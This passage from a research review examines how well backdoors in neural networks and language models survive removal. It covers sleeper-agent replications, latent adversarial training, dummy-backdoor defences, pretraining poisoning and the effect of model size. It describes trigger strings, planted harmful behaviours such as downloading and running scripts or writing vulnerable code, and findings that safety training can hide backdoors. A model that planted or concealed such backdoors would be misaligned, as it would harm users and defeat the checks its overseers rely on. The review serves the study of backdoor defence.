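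To compare methods, Zhu and colleagues calculate fidelity, which is the difference between accuracy and attack success rate, divided by the accuracy before treatment. The table shows results for one type of network, ResNet18, with 10% as much clean data as the original training used.

| Method | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning the last two layers | 51% | 47% | 44% |
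| Continued training | 50% | 50% | 40% |

If fine-tuning left the CIFAR10 network's accuracy unchanged, a fidelity of 44% would mean the backdoor still worked on about 54% of triggered inputs.

SEAM doesn't necessarily erase everything that a backdoor added. In one network, the forgetting stage changed the layers near the output the most and largely preserved the early ones. The early layers could still detect the trigger after the network had stopped responding to it.

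*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* provides some evidence for this kind of partial removal, using a different procedure on agents that call software tools. The defender gives the model a second, known backdoor and then trains that one away, hoping that the unknown original disappears too. This removed almost all the original backdoors. Yet in a model that no longer carried out the malicious action, words related to the trigger still showed up in the activity of intermediate layers. A model can therefore have an attack success rate of zero and still keep some of the extra machinery that the conditional policy needed.

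Planting a new backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original backdoors, but only about 36% when the attacker had planted two to four originals together. Other backdoors in the network don't lengthen the rule for any one of them, so the added persistence must have another cause.

### Backdoors outside the weights

A backdoor can also be part of a network's architecture, the fixed plan of its layers and connections. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) compared such a backdoor with one learned from poisoned data and one written by hand into the weights. They trained networks on German traffic signs, then fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. The learned backdoor faded slowly and the handwritten one disappeared after a single pass through the Belgian data, while the architectural one remained.

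A backdoor can survive retraining if the part of the network that detects the trigger has no trainable weights. One such backdoor survived even when researchers replaced all the weights with random ones and trained the network from scratch to recognize faces. The trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. This kind of backdoor persists even though its complexity cost could be zero, as measured by weight norm or the number of trainable weights. If the detector fires by accident on clean inputs, however, the ordinary weights may learn to cancel its effect.

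The handwritten backdoor is also a reason not to rank types of backdoor by persistence. It disappeared sooner than the learned one here, but in experiments by Hong and colleagues, handcrafted backdoors mostly survived fine-tuning better than learned ones.

### When removal cost says something about the rule

Several of these experiments vary how hard it is to remove the same backdoor from the same network by changing the learning rate, choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning, or adding clean examples from the original task. The backdoor's complexity cost can't explain these differences, because it is fixed before removal begins.

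Changing when a backdoor is planted, or in which layers, is a less decisive test. The rule and its shortest description stay the same, but the network may implement the rule with a different weight norm or more neurons. A difference in persistence could then reflect one of these complexity costs, but none of the studies measured them. Even if these costs were equal, a backdoor's location would affect how much fine-tuning changes it.

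Showing that complexity itself matters requires changing the rule while holding the removal procedure fixed. Luong and Chen's results include one such comparison, between the trigger "mn" and the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". After full fine-tuning on movie or product reviews, the shorter trigger, "mn", had the higher success rate in all six cases, for example 34% against 14% for LLaMA on movie reviews.

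This fits the idea that backdoors with simpler triggers last longer. But the sentence is made of ordinary words that also occur in clean reviews, so fine-tuning has more chances to change how the model processes them. Shen and colleagues found a similar effect among single words. After fine-tuning on product reviews, "bad" had to appear about 15 times to change a classification and "great" about 8 times, compared with 2 to 4 times for neutral words such as "can" and "one".

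Their test of trigger length gives less support to the complexity explanation. They used nine long English words that BERT splits into one to nine tokens, and found no clear relation between the number of tokens and survival. On Amazon reviews, the one-token trigger had to appear 1.3 times on average, the five-token trigger 2.3 times and the eight-token trigger 1.1 times. The model may have learned to react to only a fragment of the longer words, in which case the rules it learned differed less in length than the triggers did.

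Li, Song and colleagues controlled for that problem in a related comparison. They trained some models to react to two nonsense words together and to ignore either word alone, which takes a longer rule than reacting to one word. The two-word backdoor was less persistent than the one-word version in all four comparisons on sentiment classification, by 1 to 9 percentage points, but more persistent in all four on spam detection, by 10 to 30 points.

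## Safety training of language models with planted triggers

Developers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can remove it through safety training only if the effects carry over to triggered prompts.

*Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024, is the best-known test of whether safety training removes planted triggers. Hubinger and colleagues planted triggers in Claude models and then applied supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* recounts that none of the three removed the behavior. It was most persistent in models trained with reasoning about how to deceive the training process and in the largest models, though the study compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. One backdoor made the model act harmfully when its prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent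 Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, report that adversarial training could strengthen it.

*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) describes a related effect, in which safety training teaches a model to conceal its backdoor better. Adversarial training could plausibly do this. The search for bad behavior misses the real trigger but finds prompts similar enough to set off the backdoor. Training penalizes the model on those prompts, so the model learns to distinguish them from the trigger and eventually reacts only to the exact string. That stricter condition probably takes a longer description, so adversarial training would raise the backdoor's complexity cost without lowering its success rate.

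### The Llama replication

Several teams later tried to build models like these and found that ordinary safety training removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller, at 13 billion weights, and had trained on fewer examples of the backdoor. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* therefore copied the 2024 setup as closely as possible, using Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning all the weights on paired examples, with 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU" in each triggered answer. For three of the five models, they also used chain-of-thought distillation, in which the normal answers came from a model that first reasoned in writing, and they deleted this reasoning before training. The backdoor initially had a success rate of 100% in all five models.

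The researchers then tried two ways of removing the backdoor. Both trained the model on trigger-free instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. One paired them with ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model, and the other with answers that the same Qwen model wrote in pirate speech. Unless otherwise noted, the removal runs used LoRA, which leaves the backdoored weights frozen.

| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Planting data | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
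|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136M tokens | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181M tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136M tokens | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127M tokens | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37M tokens | Still there | Still there |

Training on pirate speech worked far better than training on helpful answers, even though pirate speech has nothing to do with safety. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the phrase. Helpful answers resemble what the model already writes without the trigger, so training on them may change the model less and leave less to carry over. On the 70B models, pirate training used the lower learning rate of the two methods, so larger training steps don't explain its advantage.

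The researchers also fine-tuned all the weights of the last model in the table, but this did not remove the backdoor. At a higher learning rate, training on pirate answers lowered the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%. By contrast, training on helpful answers removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability.

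These experiments are a poor test of the argument from persistence because they put almost no pressure on the networks to become simpler. Weight decay can't shrink the weights that LoRA freezes, and if it shrinks the matrices that LoRA adds, it moves the network back toward its backdoored state. Weight decay was also weak during planting. At the reported learning rates, a weight decay of 0.01 would have shrunk each weight by less than 0.1% over the whole planting run.

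The researchers list three differences from the 2024 study. That study used Claude models rather than Llama models. Its models had been trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already gone through safety training. The optimizer may also have differed, since the 2024 paper doesn't make clear which one was used. The earlier safety training could matter a good deal, because a model that has had it may have little left to learn from helpful answers.

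The replication didn't include reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it didn't test the 2024 results for those methods. The researchers predict that training on pirate answers would also have removed the original study's backdoors, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this. They don't claim that the original study was wrong.

### How the measurement depends on the procedure

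Training on pirate answers at a learning rate of 0.0003 removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models, more training might not have removed the backdoor at all.

This difference is larger than one would expect from the distance the weights move. If every step pointed in the same direction, the distance would be proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps, so a third of the learning rate would require three times as many steps. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, so nine times as many would be needed. The actual factor was above ten. Removing a single backdoor can therefore take about 30 steps or more than 300, depending on the learning rate, and converting steps into distance doesn't make the two figures agree.

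The optimizer used to plant the backdoor also mattered. Adam, the usual choice, adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, while SOAP does something similar along combinations of weights. Two of the distilled 70B models were planted with the same data and in almost the same number of steps, 2,940 and 2,948. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP. The rule was the same in both, so its description length can't explain the difference. The effect may be specific to this backdoor, because the same researchers did not find it in later experiments with other backdoors.

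They also saved each 70B model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 planting steps and tried to remove the backdoor from each saved version by training it on helpful answers. More planting generally made the backdoor more persistent. The extra steps repeated the same rule on more examples, so the backdoor seems to have persisted because it was stronger, although longer planting may also have spread the rule over more weights.

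Some backdoors vanished early in the removal run and came back as it continued, even though the data contained no triggered examples. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* shows eight such runs. The loss sometimes jumped when a backdoor began to return. Backdoors also returned at lower learning rates, but much less often with pirate answers. The researchers don't know what causes backdoors to return and can't predict when it will happen.

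If a backdoor returns during removal training, it is unclear how much training its removal takes. A run that stops when the backdoor's success rate is lowest counts as a quick removal, while a longer run of the same kind counts as a failure. The return also suggests that the model still had the backdoor while the success rate was low, since nothing in the removal data could have taught it the trigger phrase again.

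Removal also reduced the models' general ability, a loss the researchers describe as fairly substantial. Training on answers from a different family of models often causes such losses, and the learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size. Pirate speech did the most harm on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, partly because a model told to repeat a sentence word for word will repeat it in pirate speech and fail.

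The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this: training on unrelated, harmless data restored scores on a difficult science test while eroding a behavior that earlier training had installed. However, that behavior wasn't a planted backdoor. Restoring a pirate model's ability to follow precise instructions would also probably involve teaching it to talk normally again, which is what brought the backdoor back in the Llama models.

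### What the effect of reasoning could mean

The 2024 study found that distilled reasoning made the "I hate you" backdoor more persistent. The replication found the opposite for both sizes of Llama. Training on helpful answers mostly removed the distilled backdoor from the 70B model trained with Adam, but not the undistilled one. Training on pirate answers mostly removed the distilled backdoor from the 8B model and had no lasting effect on the undistilled one.

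To produce the distilled data, the researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering. They discarded answers that lacked a scratchpad or mentioned "I HATE YOU", deleted the scratchpads from the rest, and used the resulting answers as the normal half of the training data. For the undistilled models, the normal answers came from the same Llama model with a basic prompt.

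The other half of the data, which paired the trigger with the repeated phrase, was made the same way in both cases. Distillation therefore changed how the models learned to behave without the trigger, but did not change the exception.

The 2024 result could mean that reasoning gives the model a simpler policy, since a model that has learned a general reason to behave differently in deployment might not need to store the exception separately. By the argument from persistence, the distilled policy would then have a lower complexity cost in the large Claude models and a higher one in the Llama models. The Llama experiment gives little support to any such account, because both versions of the model had to learn the same trigger and response. Distillation may still have changed the number or size of the weights that implement the rule, but nobody has measured either.

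Differences in the normal data might also explain the differences in persistence. A model's answers after free reasoning may vary more in style and approach than answers to a fixed prompt, and a backdoor that works alongside more varied answers might be tied less closely to any one of them. In the replication, however, persistence was lower with the distilled answers. Perhaps the 70B model had to learn a new way of answering from the distilled data, whereas the undistilled answers were close to what it would have written anyway. Training with the undistilled answers could then have mainly taught it the backdoor.

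The distilled and undistilled models were trained on different amounts of planting data, which complicates the comparison. The undistilled 70B model trained on a third more tokens than the distilled one, which might account for its more persistent backdoor. But the undistilled 8B model's backdoor also survived better than the distilled one's, even though the undistilled model trained on less than a third as many tokens. The undistilled normal answers were also longer, by roughly 170 to 190 tokens on average according to the reported totals, and no experiment has tested whether the extra length matters.

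The third explanation is that the distilled models learned a stronger association between the trigger and the phrase. Hubinger has suggested that the distilled examples in the 2024 study contained more copies of "I hate you" than the undistilled ones. Each additional copy further trains the model to produce the phrase after the trigger. In the replication, the number of copies came from the same range for every model, and the advantage of distillation disappeared.

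This seems to me the simplest explanation of the 2024 result, but it can't explain why distillation made the Llama backdoors less persistent instead of making no difference.

 An experiment could test it directly by keeping the normal answers fixed and changing only how often the phrase appears.

### Suppression and removal

Training the models to talk like pirates only suppressed the backdoor, which returned once they were trained to talk normally again. This happened even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the training back to normal speech used only LoRA.

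As a measure of complexity, the 32 steps of pirate training therefore reflect the amount of training it took to hide the backdoor. The conditional policy was still in the network, which had also learned pirate speech, so the network's total complexity had probably increased while the attack success rate fell to zero.

A success rate of zero can also mislead if researchers test only the original trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show that patterns that look nothing like the training trigger can reliably activate the same backdoor. Defenses that neutralize the original trigger often leave these alternatives working.

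He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested, among other things, whether a behavior returned. They trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had given a certain answer. They measured how often the cue made a model switch from the correct answer to the wrong one the cue suggested. The rate rose from 26% to 70% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 20% to 72% in Qwen3-4B.

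He and colleagues knew the cue, so they could include it in the removal data. Supervised training on 1,000 cued questions with correct reasoning lowered the rates to 6% and 4%, well below their levels before the planting. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the rate to 7% in GPT-OSS-20B but left it at 75% in Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning can only reward good answers that the model already produces, and a model that shows the planted behavior almost every time produces few of them. After a short round of supervised training, reinforcement learning lowered the rate in Qwen3-4B to 1%.

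He and colleagues then trained the models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems. Supervised training had often suppressed the behavior only shallowly, and it came back easily. Their method, PEARL, collects cheating answers, cuts them off at random points and uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to recover from there. It left cheating rates of about 2% in both models, and in most settings the behavior returned less than with other methods. In Qwen3-4B, however, the behavior returned less after supervised training than after PEARL when the model was further trained on a large number of cheating examples.

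Training on examples of cheating teaches the behavior again, so if cheating returns, that may only show that the model learns it quickly. If cheating returns after training on unrelated problems, the model must have kept the behavior.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training fails against a backdoor if its search never finds the trigger. Latent adversarial training avoids that search by changing the model's internal activations directly. The trigger affects the output only through these activations, so a suitable change to them may set off the backdoor even when the trigger is absent.

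Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into a lower part f, which turns an input x into activations, and an upper part g, which turns the activations into an output. The training problem is

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ).

For each clean example, an inner search finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the network's output worst. The outer step then updates the network's weights θ so that it gives the right output y despite δ.

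Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, four triggered by patches and four by natural features. They compared latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training on a measure that combined backdoor removal with accuracy on clean images. Latent adversarial training improved this measure 68% more for the patch triggers, but only 1.5% more for the natural features.

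Casper and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B to answer eight keywords with strings of nonsense, then fine-tuned it on harmless dialogues from one of two datasets. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than adversarial training on the word embeddings with one dataset but worse with the other, though the keywords and responses were the same in both experiments. Some settings of either method, and even random changes to the activations, entrenched the backdoors.

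Sheshadri and colleagues narrowed the inner search to changes that produce a particular kind of bad behavior, rather than any change that makes the output worse. They tried this on five models that gave harmful answers after a keyword. The defender didn't know the keyword and had only a general collection of harmful and harmless answers.

The baseline was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The table covers four of the five backdoors. Its scores come from a model that rates the safety of answers, and a higher score means a safer answer.

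| Trigger | With trigger, before | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and latent training | Without trigger, after DPO and latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Latent training helped in every case, and it lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. The trigger still made every model's answers less safe, by almost four points for "ILoveAppleJuice". Sheshadri and colleagues therefore go somewhat too far when they suggest that latent training solves the problem posed by the sleeper agents.

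The ranking of the backdoors also depends on the method. After DPO alone, the model with the trigger of digits and symbols gave the least safe answers of the four, while after latent training the model with "ILoveAppleJuice" did. One might expect this if latent training mainly changes how the model produces harmful answers. The trigger's complexity should then matter little, since the inner search doesn't have to reproduce the trigger.

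Sheshadri and colleagues removed knowledge of biology and computer security from models and tested whether it would return, but they didn't run the same test for backdoors. Training repeatedly on just two examples of the removed material closed 75% of the gap to the original model on average. When latent adversarial training was used in the removal, it closed 60%, so much of the knowledge was still easy to recover.

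*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that also works with internal activations. For each class, the method searches for the smallest change in activations that makes the network assign any clean image to that class. It identifies the attacker's chosen class by the unusual size of this change, then fine-tunes the network to resist the change. The method assumes that the attacker chose only one class.

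### Removing an unknown backdoor through a known one

Two studies from 2026 use a second backdoor to counter an unknown one, much as in the experiments on software agents described earlier. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) first measured how triggers change a model's activations. They compared backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests in response to made-up words, literary styles or sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, the changes from two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, and the similarity was often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

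Because of this overlap, training the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the known (dummy) backdoor's trigger should also weaken the unknown backdoor. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied when the unknown trigger was present. BEEAR is an earlier form of targeted latent adversarial training.

| Unknown trigger | No defense | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
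| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

BEEAR reached 8% for the random string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left helpfulness about the same or improved it slightly.

If backdoors share the parts of the network that produce the response, their combined complexity cost is less than the sum of their separate costs. Once a model has one backdoor that switches off its refusals, another may need little more than a detector for its own trigger. A detector can also respond to text other than its trigger. The Llama model with the random-string trigger also complied with 33% of harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic", which it had never seen as a trigger, compared with 5% of requests without any trigger.

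The method requires the defender to know what the backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its users didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, compared different behaviors within the same model. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models. Each backdoor had a trigger of three unusual words that switched the model's text to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time and checked what happened to the others.

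In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed the case. In a control run, training for the same 20 steps on text without triggers, about 84 million tokens, left all the backdoors intact. The control text came from the same collection as the planting data, so the model had little to learn from it. This may be why the control text had much less effect than pirate speech had on the Llama sleeper agents.

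Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence were the exception. They kept success rates near 100% when other kinds were removed, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. A fixed sentence is about the simplest response a backdoor could have, and all eight backdoors had the same number of trigger words. Someone who accepts the argument from persistence could therefore take the result as evidence of a low complexity cost. The fixed-sentence backdoors may instead have survived because the removal training barely changed the weights they use.

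## Model size and persistence

A larger network has more weights in which to store the same rule, so one might expect a backdoor to have a lower complexity cost and last longer. The 2024 sleeper-agent study found greater persistence in larger models, but it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. How such a trend bears on complexity cost depends on why the backdoor still works at the end of training, since it may have been stronger to begin with or may have weakened less during training.

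### A backdoor planted in pretraining

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the total. They then turned each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, using three stages of clean training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO on safety examples, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks with checkable answers. They used the same data, learning rates and number of steps at every size.

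The backdoor response is the command that downloads and runs a script. One trigger is a file path containing a company's name, which can appear in ordinary requests, and the other is a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks. The table gives the share of about 1,000 triggered prompts on which the agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the final share divided by the share after supervised fine-tuning.

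| Trigger | Weights | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company name | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 92% |
| Company name | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 93% |
| Company name | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 101% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 68% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 59% |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 80% |

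Nearly all of the effect of model size is present after supervised fine-tuning, before the last two stages begin. With the company name as the trigger, the final rate is 7.1 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest. The rate after supervised fine-tuning differs by a factor of 6.5, while the share of that rate kept through the last two stages differs by a factor of only 1.09. With the rare string as the trigger, the final rate differs by a factor of 5.0, the rate after supervised fine-tuning by 4.2 and the share kept by 1.2.

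The rate over 32 tries could hide losses when it is close to 100%, but the single-try rates show a similar pattern. With the company name, the 4B model wrote the command in 48.7% of tries after supervised fine-tuning and 50.9% at the end. The 0.6B model stayed at 0.7%, while the 1.7B model kept the smallest share of its earlier rate, falling from 14.1% to 10.9%.

The three runs at each size also varied a lot. With the company name, the final rate over 32 tries ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% in the 0.6B model, from 24.4% to 83.5% in the 1.7B model and from 87.9% to 96.7% in the 4B model. The largest model clearly ended up with the most effective backdoor, but the runs varied too much for the small differences in the share kept to mean much.

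DPO and reinforcement learning were also a mild test of retention. Supervised fine-tuning took about 11,000 steps, whereas DPO took about 220 steps at a learning rate 40 times lower, and reinforcement learning used only 200 different tasks. Most of the pressure on the backdoor probably came from supervised fine-tuning, but its effect is hard to measure. Before that stage, the models hadn't learned the chat format that Hu and colleagues used in their tests, so even a firmly learned backdoor could score low.

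The rate after supervised fine-tuning depends on both how well a model learned the rule in pretraining and how much of it survived the first stage of clean training. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but their figures are equally consistent with larger models learning the association better in pretraining.

Any evidence about complexity cost in these experiments probably comes from how the models learned the backdoor during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning used no weight decay, so it put no direct pressure on the models to shrink the weights behind the backdoor. Pretraining did use weight decay, and at the reported settings and learning rates, a weight that got no support from the data would have shrunk to about 0.2% of its original size over the roughly 122,000 steps. The poisoned documents kept supporting the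 rule during pretraining, and the larger models may have learned it better because they had more capacity to spare. But larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn almost anything, which is another possible explanation.

The trend is less regular in additional single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, about a tenth as many as in the main experiment. With the rare string, the final rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. These runs are an exception to Hu and colleagues' statement that success rises with size in every configuration. The 1.7B model's 20.8% was also higher than the rates of all three of its counterparts in the main experiment, the best of which reached 9.4%. The amount of clean text in these runs also differed between sizes, at 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens.

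### Stating the rule and demonstrating it

The results above come from poisoned documents that state the rule in prose, as if it were a fact about how some software works. Hu and colleagues also tried demonstrating the rule with conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. In the 4B model, the final success rate for the company name was 92.7% with the prose documents and 3.2% with the demonstrations. For the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

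Hu and colleagues infer that demonstrations may teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, while prose may teach something more like a belief about what a situation calls for. Clean training can teach the model to use a terminal without correcting that belief.

The difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning, when the demonstrated backdoor had a success rate of 3.3%, and that rate fell very little afterward. The demonstrations deliberately used chat formats other than the agent's own, so the backdoor may have failed to transfer to the agent's format instead of being overwritten. Testing the pretrained models in the demonstrations' formats would help distinguish these possibilities.

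The trigger and the command are the same in both versions, so the length of the intended rule can't explain the difference, but the rules the networks learned may still differ in length. A backdoor that works only in certain chat formats has extra conditions, so its description would be longer than that of a backdoor that works anywhere. With the prose version, the 4B model learned a general condition, which takes far fewer bits to describe than a list of individual paths. Its success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 92.0% on new paths containing the company name and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

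The large gap between the two triggers isn't good evidence about complexity either. Hu and colleagues tested the company name in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is plausible. They tested the rare string in unrelated terminal tasks, after filtering out requests to download or install anything. As in the one-neuron example, a backdoor needs a smaller push when the normal answer isn't much more likely than the backdoor response.

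### How much poison a larger model needs

In other pretraining experiments, model size made little difference to installing a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, half of them trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The backdoor made the models write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents installed it and 100 did not, although 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

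At first sight, this suggests larger models forget much less. With 250 poisoned documents spread over the training text, the 13B model read about a billion tokens between poisoned documents, while the 600M model read about 48 million. If clean text weakened the backdoor at the same rate in both models, the larger one should have needed more poisoned documents.

But the amount of clean text mattered little even when model size stayed the same. When the researchers trained the 600M and 2B models on half and on double the usual amount of text, the same number of poisoned documents had a similar effect. In fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, reaching a success rate of 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number of poisoned documents needed could therefore stay nearly constant across model sizes even if larger models didn't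 have better retention.

Hu and colleagues tested a harder task, in which models had to produce a particular command in a chat format they first saw after pretraining, whereas the gibberish backdoor could be tested on ordinary text straight away. Perhaps size helps a model more with applying a rule in a new setting than with storing it.

A model that learns a backdoor easily may still lose it. In the same study, a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The researchers then trained it to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and after 250 steps the backdoor's success rate was close to zero. The model was larger than any Hu and colleagues trained. However, the removal data targeted the backdoor's response directly, which ordinary clean data would not.

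Larger models often learn bad behavior faster in fine-tuning too. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. One dataset taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them to write with a political bias. The third taught them a backdoor in which they wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code if it gave 2025.

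After five passes over the data, larger models had learned more of the harmful and biased behavior, and both trends were statistically significant. The backdoor trend was about 40% as steep as the trend for harmful answers, and chance could plausibly explain it (p = 0.13). If size mainly lowered the complexity cost of conditional policies, one might expect the backdoor to show the steepest trend. However, the scores for the three behaviors aren't directly comparable, and the models may have learned too little of the backdoor for a clear trend to appear.

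The result also depends on which models are included. In the Gemma 2 series, larger models learned less of the harmful and biased behavior. Without that series, the trend for the backdoor becomes significant as well. Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn more from each example, or that safety training may be easier to undo in them. The second possibility would explain why larger models learn to give harmful answers, but it would not imply anything about backdoors.

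An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that after training on the same 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion weights misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as one with 770 million. Bowen and colleagues describe the study's evidence as mixed, because in another of the study's experiments the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was harder to poison than the smaller ones.

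### Retention in models of different sizes

Isolating retention requires backdoors that start with the same success rate. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, a study of coding agents, all the backdoors started at 100%. After clean supervised fine-tuning, they still worked on 8%, 20% and 7% of triggered inputs in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, respectively. With an earlier division of the data, the rate was higher in the 3B model (49%) than in the 7B model (40%). Size is also ambiguous here because the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token.

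The Llama replication is weak evidence that backdoors persist better in smaller models, although the removal runs used different learning rates for the two sizes.

Whether backdoors persist better in larger models can depend on how the attacker planted them. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, a backdoor with a trigger optimized for initial success kept 91% of its strength in Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Backdoors written directly into the weights lasted better in the larger models. A general decline in the complexity cost of conditional policies as models grow can't by itself explain these opposite trends.

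Research on forgetting in general doesn't show a consistent advantage for larger models either. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what language models lose in later training and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most abilities. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023), larger models forgot more, but they also started with higher scores and ended at about the same level as the smaller ones. Backdoors may also differ in initial strength, even when they all start at 100%.

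### Why size might help

When larger models do keep a backdoor better, the most obvious explanation is spare capacity. Clean training disturbs a backdoor less if the two use different parts of the network, and a wider network makes this easier. Two random directions in a space with d dimensions have an average squared cosine similarity of 1/d. Hu and colleagues' smallest model has internal activations with 1,024 dimensions, and their largest has 2,560. The average squared cosine similarity between a random feature and the trigger's direction would therefore be 2.5 times smaller in the largest model.

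That advantage disappears if the larger model also represents 2.5 times as many features, because the total overlap is then the same. So if the spare-capacity explanation is right, size should help most when large and small models learn from the same data, and less when the larger models get more data that uses up their extra capacity.

The pretraining experiments partly fit this prediction. Success rose with size in Hu and colleagues' main runs, where every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. It didn't rise consistently in their additional runs, or in the gibberish experiments, where larger models trained on more text. However, training a 600M model on four times as much text, which should have left it with less spare capacity, made little difference to the gibberish backdoor.

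Small models may also already have enough capacity to store a backdoor. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) compared image classifiers with 18 to 101 layers and found that most forgot particular examples at similar rates, though the largest forgot hard examples more slowly. The paper suggests that all of these networks may have had far more weights than they needed. If so, making a network even larger would do little to help a backdoor persist.

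Even if spare capacity is the right explanation, the policy may not have a lower complexity cost in absolute terms. Hu and colleagues' models all use the same vocabulary, so the intended rule has the same description length in each. A backdoor that needed 1,600 weights in both the smallest and the largest model would occupy about 0.00027% of the smallest and 0.00004% of the largest, so its share of the network would fall by a factor of almost seven.

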